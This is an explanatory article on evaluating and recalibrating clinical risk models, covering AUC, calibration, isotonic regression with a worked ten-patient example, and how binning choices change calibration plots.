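# Calibrating clinical risk predictions with isotonic regression

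## Risk predictions, discrimination and calibration

A clinical risk model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they have a disease now or will have some event later. Doctors use these models to decide whom to operate on, whom to refer and whom to start on a preventive drug. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the event above patients without it. Calibration is how closely predicted risks agree with observed event rates, so that among patients given a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the event. A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Statisticians often correct this by adjusting the predicted risks without changing the model, which is called recalibration. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, maps the model's scores to event rates seen in other patients and never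 reverses the order of the scores.

### How doctors use the number

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate a person's percentage risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next 10 years. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) lists the ten inputs: age, sex, two cholesterol measurements, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and whether the person already takes blood pressure drugs or statins. US doctors now compare the estimate with fixed cut-offs in the 2026 guideline, which Khan and Eaton summarise in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Below 3%, most people get advice on diet and exercise. From 3% to just under 5%, a statin is reasonable after a discussion between doctor and patient. From 5% the guideline recommends a statin, and from 10% it recommends a high dose. The doctor can also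 adjust the estimate for things the equations leave out, such as family history, or order a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries.

The difference between a predicted risk of 4% and one of 6% can change a person's treatment. Nearly 25 million more US adults are eligible for statins under the new guideline than under the old one, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), with the largest increase among middle-aged people whose 10-year risk is low but whose 30-year risk is not. Each cut-off is also specific to the equations it was chosen for. PREVENT estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those of the older Pooled Cohort Equations, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), and about as many adults reach 3% on PREVENT as reached 5% on the older equations. A doctor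 who switched equations but kept the old 5% cut-off would unintentionally treat far fewer people.

A cut-off implies a judgement about which errors are acceptable. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often choose advanced over conservative surgery when this risk is at least 10%. On average, one in ten women at exactly 10% risk has a malignant tumour, so this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. If only 5% of women with a predicted risk of 10% had malignant tumours, surgeons would be accepting up to nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one without having chosen to.

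Patients also act on predicted probabilities. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration* that a model that overstates the chance of a live birth after IVF gives couples false hope, even if it ranks them well by their chances.

### Discrimination and the AUC

Discrimination depends only on order. Take every possible pair made up of one patient with the event and one without, and find the share of pairs in which the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk. Pairs with equal risks count half. This share is the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. If S₁ is the score of a random patient with the event and S₀ the score of a random patient without it, then

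AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

An AUC of 1 means that every patient with the event has a higher score than every patient without it, and random scores give about 0.5. AUC stands for the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of patients with the event who score above a threshold against the share of patients without the event who score above it, for every possible threshold. This area equals the proportion of pairs, each with one patient who had the event and one who didn't, in which the patient with the event has the higher score, counting ties as half. Medical papers often call the AUC the "c statistic".

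Ten invented patients will do for the arithmetic throughout. An outcome of 1 means that the patient had the event.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 |

Five patients had the event and five did not, which makes 25 pairs. Patients 8, 9 and 10 each outrank all five patients without the event, giving 15 correct pairs. Patient 6 outranks four of the five, all except patient 7. Patient 3, who had the event despite a predicted risk of 0.20, outranks only patients 1 and 2. The total is 15 + 4 + 2 = 21, so the AUC is 21/25, or 0.84.

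### Calibration

Write Y = 1 for a patient who has the event and Y = 0 for one who does not. A model is calibrated if, for every risk p that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | predicted risk = p) = p.

Calibration means that, of all the patients with predicted risk p, a fraction p have the event. The idea is older than machine learning and comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office's explanation that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, because an 80% chance is not a certainty. The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 80% of a long run of such days. Similarly, one patient's outcome cannot show whether a predicted risk of 20% was right.

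The simplest check compares averages. The ten predicted risks add up to 4.80, so their mean is 0.48, which is close to the observed event rate of 5/10, or 0.50. Agreement between these averages is the loosest of several senses of calibration, since risks that are too high for some patients can cancel out risks that are too low for others. The full definition can't be checked here because each predicted risk occurs only once, so the event rate at 0.30, for example, can only be 0 or 1. Researchers have the same problem even with thousands of patients, so they group patients with similar risks and draw a calibration plot.

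Good discrimination and good calibration do not imply each other. If all ten patients are given a risk of 0.50, the model is perfectly calibrated on them, since half had the event, but every pair is tied and the AUC falls to 0.5. If the original risks are all halved instead, their order doesn't change and the AUC is still 0.84, but the mean predicted risk is now 0.24 against an event rate of 0.50.

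These ten patients illustrate the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real models. If patient 3 had not had the event, the AUC would rise from 0.84 to 0.96 (23 of 24 pairs) and the observed rate would fall to 0.40. For a precise calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

Real models can also have similar discrimination but different calibration. In a validation study of 2 million UK patients described in the same article, two models of 10-year cardiovascular risk had almost identical AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. Choosing by AUC alone would therefore favor Framingham,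 even though it selects nearly twice as many men because it overestimates their risk.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, found something similar among 79,497 people in China. For the 63,845 men, the C-index, a measure of discrimination similar to the AUC but for events that happen over time, was 0.675 with the Pooled Cohort Equations and 0.685 with both PREVENT and China-PAR, a Chinese model. Yet the observed event rate was 0.65 times the predicted rate for the Pooled Cohort Equations, 0.82 times for China-PAR and 1.29 times for PREVENT. Li and colleagues describe the first of these as a 34.9% overestimate, which is relative to the predicted rate. Relative to the observed rate, the predictions were about 54% too high (1/0.651 ≈ 1.54).

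Researchers often don't report calibration. *Before Sepsis Strikes* reviewed 45 studies of AI for predicting sepsis and its complications after major abdominal surgery and found that only 9 reported an explicit calibration analysis.

### Why many scores are not probabilities

A model can be miscalibrated from the start because of how its algorithm produces scores, or become miscalibrated when it is applied to patients unlike those it was built on.

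Boosted trees are decision trees fitted one after another, each with extra weight on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, studied them on eight problems, two of them medical. With AdaBoost, the classic version, the scores moved away from 0 and 1 and collected around the middle. The algorithm works hardest on cases near the boundary between the classes, at the expense of the easy ones. When they instead trained full-sized trees to minimise log loss, which punishes confident errors heavily, the trees soon separated the training cases perfectly and the scores ran towards 0 and 1. Neither distortion is inevitable. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, compared several kinds of model on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. XGBoost, a popular form of boosting,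 had a calibration slope of 0.96 on both datasets where they used it without rebalancing. (A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the risks are too extreme.)

A random forest also consists of many trees, but each is grown separately. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) describes the common practice of using the fraction of trees that assign a patient to the event class as the patient's probability. That fraction measures agreement among trees rather than an event rate. If a patient's true risk is 30% and every tree correctly finds that most similar patients did not have the event, every tree assigns "no event" and the forest predicts 0%. Forests still often give good probabilities in practice, but their probabilities can also be badly wrong. A forest that Andersen and colleagues trained to predict low blood sugar in intensive care had an AUC of 0.88 but a calibration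 slope of 0.11.

Support vector machines do not produce probabilities. They draw a boundary between the two classes and score each patient by the signed distance from it, which can be any number, positive or negative. A loss function is "proper" if a model minimises it, on average, by giving the true probabilities, and *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) notes that the hinge loss used to train support vector machines is not proper.

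Class weighting inflates predicted risks. When an event is rare, modellers often give extra weight to the few patients who had it, or duplicate them, so that patients with and without the event count equally in training. If 4% of patients have the event, each of them counts 24 times (96/4), which multiplies the odds of the event by 24. A patient whose true risk is 4% then gets a prediction of 50%, and one whose true risk is 1% gets about 20%. Because every patient's odds rise by the same factor, their ranking doesn't change, so the AUC doesn't reveal the error.

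Measured results are very close to this arithmetic. In one of Andersen and colleagues' datasets, 4.0% of participants had undiagnosed diabetes. Duplicating those participants until the groups were equal left XGBoost's AUC at 0.83 but moved the calibration intercept, roughly the correction that the predicted log-odds need, from −0.20 to −3.27. The expected drop was 3.18, the natural logarithm of 24, because there were 24 participants without diabetes for each one with it. Class weights had much the same effect in *NEUROCOG-DysNet*, a screening model for dyslexia with a prevalence of about 10.7%. Its intercept was −2.17, and full balancing would predict about −2.12.

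The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers a popular rebalancing method that creates synthetic patients with the rarer outcome. None of the 71 empirical studies in its collection reports a calibration measure.

### Training, calibration and test sets

Recalibration requires patients whose scores and outcomes are both known. These should not be the patients used to build the model, because the model has already been fitted to their outcomes. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana describe the extreme case, in which boosting scores every training patient who had the event above every training patient who did not. Isotonic regression fitted to those same patients then returns only 0s and 1s.

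Researchers usually divide the patients into three separate groups. They fit the model on the training set, fit the recalibration on the calibration set, and evaluate the result on the test set, which they have not used until then. *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma* used 4,914 children for training, 1,638 for calibration and 2,808 for testing, and kept the proportion with asthma the same in each group.

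Setting patients aside to fit the recalibration leaves fewer for training the model, which can be a serious loss in a small study, but cross-validation avoids this. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana split their data into three parts, trained a model on two, scored the third, and rotated until every case had a score from a model that was not trained on it. They then fitted the recalibration to all of those scores together. The test set still has to stay out of the whole procedure, because a recalibration will look better than it is when tested on the patients used to fit it.

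## How isotonic regression recalibrates a model

Isotonic regression turns the score of each patient in the calibration set into a new risk. It assumes only that patients with higher scores have, on average, at least as high a risk as patients with lower scores, so the curve from scores to risks can take any shape that never falls. The idea of recalibrating models this way comes from *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* by Zadrozny and Elkan (2002). They applied it to support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes models (which treat every input as independent evidence), as Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) recount in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*. Ayer and colleagues had published the algorithm in 1955, in a paper on estimating a distribution from incomplete information.

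### The least-squares problem

Sort the n patients in the calibration set from the lowest score to the highest. Let yᵢ be the outcome of patient i (1 or 0) and rᵢ the new risk. Isotonic regression chooses r₁, …, rₙ to make

(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)²

as small as possible while keeping r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ. Without the order constraint, the best choice would be rᵢ = yᵢ, which has no error but only repeats the outcomes. With the constraint, a patient can get a high risk only if everyone with a higher score gets one at least as high, so each new risk depends on the outcomes of other patients with similar scores. The problem has exactly one solution.

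### Pooling the ten patients

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm orders patients by predicted risk and starts with each patient as a separate block, whose value is that patient's outcome. Whenever a block has a higher value than the next block up, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the event rate of all its patients. It then checks the merged block against its neighbours, because a merge can create a new violation. It stops when the values never fall from one block to the next.

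In order of score, the ten patients' outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Patients 1 and 2 are already in order. Patient 3 had the event and patient 4 did not, so the algorithm merges them into a block with an event rate of 1/2. Patient 5 did not have the event, and 1/2 is higher than 0, so patient 5 joins the block and lowers its rate to 1/3. Patient 6 had the event, and the rate may rise from 1/3 to 1. Patient 7 did not, so the algorithm merges 6 and 7 into a block with a rate of 1/2. That is above 1/3, so the algorithm does not change the lower block. Patients 8, 9 and 10 all had the event, so the algorithm does not merge them.

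| Step | Values for patients 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Start from the outcomes | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Merge 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Add 5 to the block | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Merge 6 and 7 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, 1 |

Neighbours with equal values count as one block, so the result has four: patients 1–2, 3–5, 6–7 and 8–10.

A block that has grown can also merge with the block below it. If patients 8 and 9 had not had the event, the block starting at patient 6 would have grown to four patients with a rate of 1/4. That is lower than the rate of 1/3 in the block below it, so the two would have merged into a single block of seven patients with a rate of 2/7.

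Any single patient's risk can also be calculated without merging. Among the runs of consecutive patients that contain patient i, find the highest event rate for each possible last patient. Patient i's risk is the lowest of these rates. For patient 4, it is 1/3, from the run of patients 3 to 5, which is the same answer that merging gives.

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, falls from 0.1615 to 0.1167. The prediction for patient 4, who did not have the event, gets slightly worse, rising from 0.30 to 0.33. The improvement for patient 3, who did have the event and whose predicted risk rises from 0.20 to 0.33, more than makes up for this.

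Recalibration could not have increased the squared error on these ten patients. The original risks already rise with the score, so they are among the candidates for the least-squares fit, and the best fit can't have a larger error than they do. The improvement is therefore no evidence that the new risks would do better on an eleventh patient.

### Why each block's value is its own event rate

Suppose patients 3 and 4 were the only patients. Patient 3 had the event and patient 4 did not, so the error would be smallest with r₃ = 1 and r₄ = 0, but the constraint requires r₃ ≤ r₄. If r₃ were below r₄, raising r₃ or lowering r₄ slightly would reduce the error without breaking the constraint, so the best solution gives both patients the same risk. The single number with the smallest total squared distance from a set of 0s and 1s is their mean, which is the event rate. The same argument applies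 to any two neighbouring blocks whose event rates are in the wrong order.

Isotonic regression sorts patients into bins and replaces each prediction with the event rate in its bin. The outcomes determine the number of bins and their edges. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel prove that every method that is exactly calibrated on its own fitting data divides patients into groups and gives each group its average outcome. Unlike most such methods, isotonic regression has no settings to tune. With ordinary bins, an analyst has to choose their number and edges, and a decision tree needs a limit on its growth.

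Exactly one in three patients with a new risk of 1/3 had the event, and the event rate equals the new risk in every other block too. Isotonic regression always gives zero calibration error on the fitting data, as Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) show in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*. The ten new risks add up to 5, the number of events, while the original risks added up to 4.80.

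Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, prove that the algorithm gives the best non-decreasing fit under squared error and every other well-behaved proper loss function, including log loss. On the ten patients, log loss falls from 0.478 to 0.330, the lowest value any non-decreasing set of risks can reach.

*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves a similar guarantee for decisions. On the fitting data, using the recalibrated risks never leads to more total harm than using the original ones, whatever the cut-off, if the cut-off matches how bad a missed event is relative to an unnecessary treatment. A cut-off of 25% means that one missed event is as bad as three unnecessary treatments. With the original risks, a doctor using that cut-off would treat patients 4 to 10, three of them unnecessarily,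 and miss patient 3's event. With the new risks, the doctor would also treat patient 3, and the total harm would fall from the equivalent of six unnecessary treatments to three.

The order constraint also limits how closely the fit can follow chance patterns. Berta and colleagues tested this on a standard non-medical dataset for predicting forest cover type. They recalibrated a logistic regression with isotonic regression and, separately, with a method that keeps splitting the scores into smaller bins without regard to order. As the number of unconstrained bins grew, log loss kept falling on the calibration set but rose on the test set. Isotonic regression had no permitted splits left at about the point where its test loss was lowest. This was one model on one dataset, and isotonic regression can still overfit when the calibration set is small.

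### A risk for a new patient

The least-squares problem determines risks only at the scores in the calibration set. A new patient with a score of 0.50 falls between patient 5 (score 0.40, new risk 1/3) and patient 6 (score 0.55, new risk 1/2), so the problem doesn't determine which risk to give.

When a new score falls between two calibration scores, Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel give it the risk of the lower one, which produces a step function. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, suggest assigning the new score to a block, such as the block of the nearest calibration score. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, use the midpoint of the two neighbouring risks for prediction and a step function for interpreting the groups. The widely used libraries scikit-learn and Apache Spark interpolate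 linearly between the two risks, according to their *IsotonicRegression* and *Regression* pages, respectively.

| Rule | Risk at score 0.12 | Risk at score 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Step function | 0 | 0.33 |
| Nearest calibration score | 0 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the neighbours | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Straight line between neighbours | 0.07 | 0.44 |

A doctor with a 10% cut-off would treat the patient scoring 0.12 only under the midpoint rule. With thousands of calibration patients, the gaps between neighbouring scores shrink, so few new patients fall into a gap where two blocks meet. The choice of rule can still matter in a small study, or among the few high-scoring patients when the disease is rare.

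Scores outside the calibration range need a separate rule. The highest score among the ten patients is 0.95, and a new patient may well score 0.97. The usual rule is clipping, which gives the new patient the risk at the nearest end of the range. Apache Spark clips automatically, and so does the calibration package behind pycalib's *IsotonicRegression*. The scikit-learn regressor returns a missing value unless the user asks for clipping or an error message. H2O, another library, also returns a missing value by default, according to its *out_of_bounds* page. A hospital that moved a recalibrated model from one library to another could therefore find that its highest-scoring patients no longer received a risk estimate.

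Software packages can also disagree when scores are tied. Patients with the same score must get the same risk, so software should average their outcomes before it starts merging. In Apache Spark's *Isotonic regression result differs from sklearn implementation*, a user reported a test with nine cases. Four of them shared the lowest score, and one of those four was positive. Scikit-learn gave all four a value of 0.25, while Spark gave them 0. Spark's developers corrected this in version 3.4.0. Ties are common in medicine because many clinical scores are whole-number point totals, and studies that used an older Spark version on a small dataset may contain the error.

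### Ranking, ties and the convex hull

Isotonic regression never puts a patient below someone who had a lower score, but it does create ties. Patients 3, 4 and 5 had different predicted risks and now have the same one.

Recalibration raises the AUC on the ten patients from 0.84 to 0.90. The original model ordered 21 of the 25 pairs correctly. Three of the four pairs it got wrong (patients 3 and 4, 3 and 5, and 6 and 7) are now ties, which count half, so the total rises to 22.5. The fourth pair, patients 3 and 7, is still in the wrong order.

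Berta and colleagues prove that the ROC curve after isotonic regression is always the convex hull of the original curve, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched over the top of it. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil had already shown in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (2007) that isotonic regression and the convex hull construction are equivalent. Silva Filho and colleagues give "the ROC convex hull method" as another name for isotonic calibration.

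Counting events shows why isotonic regression turns the ROC curve into its convex hull. With the ten patients ordered from lowest to highest score, the running totals of events are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. On a plot of these totals against the number of patients so far, a string pulled tight underneath the points, from the origin to the last one, touches them after 2, 5, 7 and 10 patients. Its four segments have slopes of 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which are the four fitted risks. An ROC curve plots the same information on rescaled axes, with events counted from the highest score down. The rescaling keeps straight lines straight, so the string becomes the hull. For these patients, the hull joins the points (0, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.2, 0.8), (0.6, 1) and (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.90.

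The AUC therefore can't fall on the fitting data, but it can fall on new patients. Suppose one new patient scores 0.25 and does not have the event, and another scores 0.35 and does. The original model ranks this pair correctly. After recalibration both have a risk of 1/3, so the pair is tied and counts as only half correct in the AUC. If the true event rate rises with the score within a block, merging the risks discards that information. Scikit-learn's user guide *Probability calibration* warns that isotonic regression can change the AUC for this reason and describes the change as within the uncertainty of the predictions.

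Ties also cause a practical problem when doctors use a model to set priorities. A clinic with one free appointment can't use recalibrated risk to choose between three patients who all have the same value. It can order patients by the original score and use the recalibrated risk for decisions that depend on a cut-off.

### Risks of exactly 0 and 1

Patients 1 and 2 now have a risk of exactly 0, and patients 8, 9 and 10 a risk of exactly 1. Isotonic regression often produces risks of exactly 0 or 1. If no two patients have the same score, everyone scoring below the lowest-scoring patient with the event gets a risk of 0, and everyone scoring above the highest-scoring patient without it gets a risk of 1. When the event is rare, the group at 0 can be large, but a group at 1 is less likely because some patients without the event usually score near the top.

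A block of two event-free patients is weak evidence for a risk of 0. If the true risk were 50%, both patients would still be event-free a quarter of the time. Even 300 event-free patients are compatible with a true risk of about 1%, since 300 patients at that risk have about a 5% chance of having no events.

Log loss is the average, over all patients, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If recalibration maps a score of 0.08 to a probability of 0 and a new patient with that score has the event, the log loss for the whole test set is infinite, even if thousands of other patients have good predictions. The Brier score averages squared errors, which are at most 1 for any patient, so the same mistake can have little effect on it.

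A risk of 0 also prevents later evidence from changing the estimate. Doctors often update a risk by multiplying the odds by a factor for each new finding, such as a positive scan, but odds of 0 stay at 0 whatever the factor.

Berta and colleagues avoid risks of 0 and 1 with Laplace smoothing, which in its usual form adds one imaginary patient with the event and one without it to each block. The four risks for the ten patients would become 1/4, 2/5, 1/2 and 4/5. The risks then no longer exactly match the blocks' event rates, and the added patient with the event can matter when events are rare. A block of fifty patients without an event would get a risk of 1/52, or 1.9%, which is too high if their true risk is 0.2%.

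The smoothing also has to happen while the blocks form, because smoothing them afterwards can reverse their order. For example, a block of one patient without the event would become 1/3, and a neighbouring block with one event among ten patients would become 1/6. A simpler option in scikit-learn is to set a lowest and a highest allowed risk. If a patient predicted to be at the lowest risk has the event, the log loss for that patient is 6.9 with a floor of 0.001 and 9.2 with a floor of 0.0001, so an analyst who reports log loss after clipping should also report the limits. Smoothed versions of isotonic regression reduce the steps as well as the extremes.

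### How many different risks, and how well calibrated

Isotonic regression can't give every patient a different risk. A block of b patients can have only the event rates 0/b, 1/b, …, b/b, and no two blocks can have the same rate. Blocks of one patient can have only the rates 0 and 1, a block of two adds 1/2, and blocks of three add 1/3 and 2/3. Ten patients can therefore have at most five different risks, for example with the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.

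Rossellini and colleagues worked out this maximum for any number of patients. The number of distinct fractions with denominators up to K grows like K², while the number of patients needed to produce them all grows like K³. The maximum number of distinct risks from n patients is therefore proportional to n^(2/3), with a constant of 3/(4π²)^(1/3), or about 0.88. A calibration set of 1,000 patients can produce at most about 88 distinct risks, and one of 10,000 at most about 409. The best earlier bound was 3n^(2/3), more than three times as high.

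Real data usually give far fewer blocks. Based on their simulations, Rossellini and colleagues expect the number to grow like n^(1/3) when patients are independent draws from one population. If the score carries no information, the number grows only like the logarithm of n. Wüthrich and Ziegel prove that when outcomes consist of a true value plus random noise, more noise leads to fewer blocks on average. In their simulated example with 100 cases, raising the noise tenfold cut the number from 46 to 13. Yes-or-no outcomes don't fit that model exactly, but the same pattern probably holds. If a recalibrated clinical model gives only a handful of distinct risks, its score may be a poor predictor of who will have the event, or the calibration set may be small.

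The number of blocks matters because it limits how wrong the new risks can be on new patients. This error is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed risk. Isotonic regression makes the ECE zero on the fitting data, but Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel note that no finite sample can guarantee exact calibration for new patients. Rossellini and colleagues proved the first useful bound on isotonic regression's ECE that assumes nothing about how scores and outcomes relate. With high probability, the ECE is at most a constant times n^(−1/6) times the square root of log n, where n is the number of patients in the fitting data.

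A rough argument gives the rate. The event rate estimated from a block of m patients has an error of about 1/√m. If n patients are divided among k blocks, each block has about n/k patients, and the typical error is √(k/n). With the largest possible number of blocks, about n^(2/3), this error is √(n^(−1/3)) = n^(−1/6). The logarithm appears because the blocks are chosen using the outcomes, so the proof has to hold for every block that the data could have produced.

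The bound shrinks slowly. Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes 64 times as many patients, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many. The true error is probably much smaller than the bound. If the number of blocks grows like n^(1/3), the same rough argument gives an error of n^(−1/3), which takes eight times as many patients to halve. Van der Laan and colleagues proved this faster rate in 2023, assuming that the true event rate doesn't swing up and down without limit as the score changes.

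The bound is too loose for a hospital to use as a certificate. With the constants in the proof and 95% confidence, it stays above 1, the largest possible ECE, until the calibration set has about 1.6 billion patients. The proof also works with the number of blocks that the fit actually produced, but for 30 blocks from 100,000 patients the upper limit is still about 0.49. The theorem is useful because it shows that the error goes to zero as the calibration set grows. A method that gives every score its own separate risk can't have such a guarantee without further assumptions.

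The theorem also requires calibration patients and new patients to be independent draws from the same population, which may not hold at a new hospital or in a later year. It bounds an average error, so a block with 1% of the patients could be wrong by 50 percentage points and add only 0.005 to the ECE. The theorem as stated applies only when each new score takes the risk of an existing block, so it does not cover straight-line interpolation, as in scikit-learn and Spark, which creates risks that belong to no block.

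### When risk does not rise with the score

Isotonic regression's one assumption, that risk never falls as the model's score rises, can be false. For example, 900 patients split into three equal groups by score might have event rates of 20% in the lowest group, 5% in the middle and 35% in the highest. This could happen if frail patients have low blood pressure and low cholesterol, which lower their scores. Because the event rate falls from the first group to the second, isotonic regression pools them and gives all 600 patients a risk of 12.5%, apart from small fluctuations at the edges.

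The 12.5% risk is calibrated in the formal sense, because about 12.5% of the patients given it have the event. The bound on ECE also holds, since it does not depend on risk rising with the score. But 12.5% is wrong for both halves of the block. With a 10% cut-off, a doctor would treat all 600 patients, including 300 whose risk is 5%. A calibration check on the new risks would not detect this error. To find it, the analyst would have to compare event rates across the original scores within the block.

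More data would not remove the pooled block. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* proves that, as the number of patients grows, the fit converges to the tight string under the true cumulative curve. That string is straight beneath any stretch where the true event rate falls, so the fit stays flat there.

If a score gives higher values to healthier patients, an increasing isotonic fit pools nearly all patients and assigns them the overall event rate. In scikit-learn, the analyst can request a decreasing fit or let the software choose the direction from the data.

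*Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) treats the order constraint as the key limitation of isotonic calibration and proposes a method that lets the fitted curve fall in places. However, a dip in the event rate may be real or may come from a few unlucky patients, and the strict constraint protects against fitting dips that are due to chance. If a dip is large and appears again in separate patients, it is usually better to fix the model, because it has ranked a whole group of patients wrongly, which no non-decreasing map can correct.

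## How the number and placement of bins change a calibration plot

A calibration plot shows observed event rates against predicted risks. The same predictions can look well or badly calibrated depending on how the analyst groups patients with similar risks or smooths across them.

### Building a binned plot

The analyst divides the scale of predicted risk into intervals, called bins, and groups patients by the bin their predicted risk falls in. Each bin becomes one point on the plot. Its horizontal position is the mean predicted risk of the patients in the bin, and its height is the share of them who had the event. The point lies on the diagonal if the two are equal. If it lies below the diagonal, the predicted risks in that bin were too high on average, and if it lies above, they were too low.

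Some analysts plot each bin's point at the middle of the bin instead of at its mean predicted risk, which can show an error that isn't in the predictions. Suppose a bin runs from 0 to 10%, and everyone in it has a predicted risk of 1% and an event rate of 1%. Plotting the point at the 5% midpoint makes these perfectly calibrated predictions look five times too high.

Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of predicted risk, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%. Equal-count bins hold equal numbers of patients, so ten of them would split 5,000 patients into groups of 500, whatever range of risk each group covers. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) traces the custom of using ten bins to a table of rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920, and notes that many researchers still use ten or fewer.

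The table lists the plot points that equal-width bins give for the ten invented patients. In the first three rows, a risk that falls exactly on a boundary goes in the upper bin.

| Bins | Patients per bin | Points (mean predicted risk, event rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5, 5 | (0.21, 0.20), (0.75, 0.80) |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | (0.075, 0), (0.25, 0.50), (0.475, 0.50), (0.70, 0.50), (0.90, 1) |
| 10 | 1 in each | (0.05, 0), (0.10, 0), (0.20, 1), (0.30, 0), (0.40, 0), (0.55, 1), (0.65, 0), (0.75, 1), (0.85, 1), (0.95, 1) |
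| 5, boundary risks to the lower bin | 3, 2, 1, 2, 2 | (0.12, 0.33), (0.35, 0), (0.55, 1), (0.70, 0.50), (0.90, 1) |

With two bins, both points are close to the diagonal and the model looks well calibrated. With five, the line jumps from 0 to 0.50, stays there across the middle of the scale and then jumps to 1. With ten, every bin holds one patient, so every point is at 0 or 1.

The two-bin plot looks reassuring only because it doesn't show the uncertainty. One of the five patients in its lower bin had the event, a rate of 20% with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72%.

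The last row uses the same five bins, but risks on a bin edge go in the lower bin, as in Xenopoulos and colleagues' formula. This moves only patients 3 and 5, whose risks are 0.20 and 0.40, but the line now falls from 0.33 to 0, rises to 1 and falls again to 0.50. Bin edges and clinical risks are often round numbers, so real plots can have the same problem.

Equal-count bins would give the same points as the first three rows because the ten risks are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, which is rarely true of clinical risks.

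### What a fixed set of bins can hide

Many medical events are rare, so most patients have low predicted risks. Consider 10,000 patients, half with a predicted risk of 2% and half with 8%. The event occurs in 200 of the first group (4%) and 300 of the second (6%). With ten equal-width bins, all 10,000 patients fall in the lowest bin. Their mean predicted risk and event rate are both 5%, so the plot is a single point on the diagonal. The model predicts half the observed risk for the first group and overestimates the risk for the second, but the two errors cancel in the average. The underestimate could change treatment, since the 3% cut-off in the US statin guideline lies between 2% and 4%.

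Two equal-count bins would separate the groups and give the points (0.02, 0.04) and (0.08, 0.06). A reader could still miss the problem, because on a 10 cm square plot with axes from 0 to 1, each point is only 2 mm from the diagonal.

Equal-count bins have the opposite weakness, as they show little about the few patients at high risk. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Nine of the ten equal-count groups had predicted risks below 20%. The tenth had a mean of about 40%, and there were no points above it. A smoothed curve through the individual patients showed that the model overestimated risk above 20%, most of all at the very top. Readers couldn't judge from the ten points alone whether this error matters. Riley and colleagues say it may matter little in practice,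 because doctors would probably treat high-risk and very-high-risk patients in the same way, and calibration was very good between 5% and 10%, where treatment decisions are more likely to depend on the predicted risk.

Equal-count and equal-width bins can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model. When Xenopoulos and colleagues plotted one set of predictions both ways, the model looked well calibrated with equal-count bins but poorly calibrated for predictions between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins.

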